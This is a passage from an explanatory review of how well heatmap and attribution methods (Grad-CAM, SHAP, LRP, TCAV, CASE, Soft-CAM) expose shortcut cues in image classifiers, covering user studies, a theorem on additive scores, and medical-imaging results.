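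Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of a faulty and a normal network on images without the cue, to imitate an auditor who does not know what the cue is. Guided backpropagation gave rather similar maps for both networks, with similarity scores from 0.64 to 0.75. The maps from the other three methods differed considerably, with scores from 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers still conclude that the methods fail to reveal the unknown cue.

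That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores alone do not establish it. Arun and colleagues found that two networks with the same design and training data also gave dissimilar maps with these three methods, with scores below 0.5 on both collections. Differences between maps are therefore normal and do not necessarily indicate a wrong cue. An auditor rarely has a second network that is known to be sound. A faithful heatmap also cannot mark the tag in an image that does not contain it.

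The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible wrong cues. The table gives the median answers for networks that relied on such a cue.

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
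|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only people who received both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty network. With TCAV, someone must name the concept in advance, so it is better for testing a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one. Among people who received no warning, those who saw heatmaps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and a normal network 4, while those who saw no explanation gave both a median of 4. The heatmaps may have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong.

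### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

These results seem to conflict with some of the best-known successes of heatmaps. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using. Afterwards, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

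This is good evidence that a heatmap can help people notice a cue, but it was a favourable case. The researchers had planted the snow, it was easy to see, and the students looked at pictures that contained it. Almost half of the students had thought of the snow without a heatmap.

The copyright tag on the horse pictures is a more impressive example, because nobody had planted it; it was a flaw in a standard collection. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with LRP heatmaps. Here too, the cue was small, visible and present in the images they examined. Their discovery is compatible with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, whose simulated auditor saw only images without the cue. Auditors often have images from the same source as the training data, so their chance of finding a cue, at least a visible one, is better than this simulation suggests.

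Heatmaps may also contain information that people overlook. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how well explanations distinguish networks that rely on a planted cue from networks that do not. It reports that explanations often distinguish the two, but in ways that people cannot readily see. This supports analysing maps with software. However, the method needs both kinds of network, and an auditor usually has only one network of unknown quality.

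In the PulmoX-Net review, the clinicians noticed that 9 of the 100 heatmaps visibly marked artefacts in the image. Heatmaps can provide this kind of warning, but the false alarms with the hospital tag show that a marked object may be irrelevant to the prediction. To find out whether the artefacts influenced the predictions, someone would have to remove them and rerun the network.

A clean heatmap is even less reassuring if someone has a reason to hide a cue, because Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that one can alter a heatmap while barely changing the network's output.

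### A theorem about scores that add up

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that two attractive properties, completeness and linearity, can prevent a mathematically stricter method from solving the problem. Completeness means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the prediction and its value at a baseline (or its average over many baselines). Linearity means that if one adds two models together, each feature's score in the combined model is the sum of its scores in the original two. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

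An example with a single feature shows how completeness can hide what a network does. Let $t$ be the brightness of a tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a fully bright one, and consider two networks:

$$f_A(t)=t,\qquad f_B(t)=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.5).$$

Both networks give 0 without the tag and 1 with a fully bright tag. Any complete method with "no tag" as its baseline must therefore give the tag a score of 1 in both. But if the tag fades to 0.9, the output of $f_A$ falls to 0.9 while that of $f_B$ rises to 1.2. A reader cannot tell from the identical scores which network will respond in which way. The proof uses linearity to extend this kind of construction to models with many features.

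The theorem applies to anyone who uses such scores to decide how a model would respond if a feature changed. If the possible models include enough functions with bends like those of $f_B$, a condition neural networks easily meet, then no rule for reading the scores is reliably better than a coin toss. This includes rules for deciding whether a model depends on a wrong cue.

The theorem describes the worst case. A particular trained network may respond to the tag quite regularly, so SHAP or integrated gradients could still be useful for it. But the two properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods, cannot guarantee a correct conclusion without further knowledge about the network.

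The theorem does not directly apply to Grad-CAM or plain gradients, because their values do not generally add up to the change in the prediction. But Grad-CAM has a separate proven failure, which occurs when a network uses a feature map in only some places.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a tag matters, one can add or remove it in many images and record the predictions, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their planted cues. This works well for a cue that someone has already thought of, and a heatmap might still help people think of a cue to test.

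### Similar heatmaps for different classes

A heatmap should also show why the network ranked one class above another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this by making two maps for each photograph, one for the network's top-ranked class and one for its second. They then measured the overlap between the highest-ranked 5% of pixels in each map. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels.

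They treated a method as sensitive to the class if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, which is a lenient standard. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly. It includes two layers of DenseNet-201, which are very different.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
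| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

For Grad-CAM, the p-value was 0.87 on ConvNeXt and about 1 on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In this one-sided test, values near 1 mean that the overlaps tended to exceed 50%, which is at least ten times the overlap expected by chance. Williamson and colleagues describe the maps as nearly identical, and their example pictures fit that description, but the test only shows that the maps often shared more than half of their most important pixels.

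They attribute DenseNet's good results to a last convolutional layer with highly selective channels, fewer than 20 of which are active on average. A simpler explanation is that a map from this layer in DenseNet-201 leaves out more than 98% of the channels behind the class score. The layer adds only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the classifier receives, and the rest come from earlier layers. The normalisation layer contains all 1,920, and four of the five older methods fail there.

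Similar heatmaps for two classes can both be correct. If the two most likely classes are breeds of terrier, the evidence for both will lie on the same dog. Suppose that one cell covers the dog's head and has a value of 4 in a feature map for wiry fur and 3 in one for pointed ears. If the first breed has weights of 2 and 1 for these features, the cell contributes 11 to its score. If the second breed has weights of 1 and 2, the cell contributes 10. Both heatmaps correctly mark the head, and after scaling for display they may look the same. Which breed scores higher depends on the relative strength of the fur and ear features, which neither map shows.

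Any map with one number per place can show where a network responds, but not which property of the image it responds to there. This matters in the search for wrong cues because a network may respond to the wrong property of the right organ, such as the contrast of a particular scanner.

CASE tries to remove the evidence that classes share. For each class, it finds the three others with which the network most often confuses it and averages their gradients. It then subtracts from the class's own gradient $\gamma$ the part that points in the same direction as this average $\bar\gamma$:

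$$\gamma^{\perp}=\gamma-\frac{\gamma\cdot\bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma.$$

In the example, if the second breed is the only rival, the gradient (2, 1) becomes (1.2, −0.6). The fur now counts for the first breed and the ears against it, which fairly describes how the breeds differ. CASE multiplies the new gradient by the feature maps to produce the heatmap.

CASE passed the overlap test everywhere, but its subtraction step almost guarantees this result, and random maps would also pass. The removal test better measures whether the maps are faithful. When the researchers removed the top 5% of pixels, the class probability for ResNet-50 fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, and the difference was not significant. On VGG-19, LayerCAM caused a significantly larger fall than CASE (0.154 against 0.132).

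Williamson and colleagues suggest that the features which distinguish two classes need not be the ones that contribute most to the probability. That is plausible, and it means that a contrastive map doesn't necessarily show what contributed most to the probability. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, another method for explaining why one class scored higher than a similar one. Such maps are useful when a doctor wants to know why a network chose one of two similar diagnoses, but they show only where the difference lies.

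### Building the map into the network

All these methods explain a network after training. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) instead makes the heatmap part of the network's calculation. It reverses the order of the last two steps of a classifier such as ResNet-50. The modified network first combines the last feature maps into one evidence map for each class, using filters one cell wide, and then averages each evidence map to get the class's score. Each cell's contribution to the score is therefore exact and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards.

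In ResNet-50, as with the original CAM, the order of the two steps does not affect the score, so the basic Soft-CAM version can compute exactly the same functions as the ordinary network. VGG-16 changes more, because its fully connected layers become filters that process each cell separately and can no longer combine evidence from different cells. However, each cell already depends on a large part of the image.

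Another advantage of making the map explicit is that training can shape it. A lasso penalty on the absolute values in the evidence maps pushes weak evidence towards zero and leaves fewer marked places. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

| Network | Photographs of the retina | Cross-sectional scans of the retina | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
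| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 99.4 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50, Soft-CAM | 89.9 | 99.4 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, Soft-CAM with lasso | 89.5 | 99.6 | 94.1 |
| VGG-16 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 95.2 |
| VGG-16, Soft-CAM | 91.5 | 99.4 | 95.7 |
| VGG-16, Soft-CAM with lasso | 91.1 | 98.8 | 95.3 |

Accuracy falls only slightly. The largest drop, about one percentage point for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, appears even without the penalty. The two versions can compute the same functions, so this drop probably comes from differences between training runs.

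The other drawbacks matter more. A hospital would have to retrain its network, and the maps would explain the new network, not the one already in use. Someone also has to choose the penalty. For pneumonia, which can cover large areas, Djoumessi and Berens tried a ridge penalty, which reduces large values without forcing small ones to zero. It gave broader maps that covered more of the radiologists' boxes, while the lasso gave smaller maps with less area outside the boxes. Both versions of the network were about 95% accurate, so accuracy gives little guidance on which penalty to choose.

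The evidence maps also have the same coarse resolution as the last feature maps, about 16 × 16 cells. A reader cannot tell from a cell's exact value which pixels it came from, or whether the network responded to a lesion, a drain or the letters of a hospital tag.

In removal tests, Soft-CAM with the lasso did better than the older methods on chest X-rays, but guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did better on photographs of the retina. The maps that did best in these tests did not always best match the doctors' annotations. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the networks may use signals that clinicians do not see. Some of these signals could be early signs of disease and others traces of a particular camera or clinic. Telling them apart would take further experiments.
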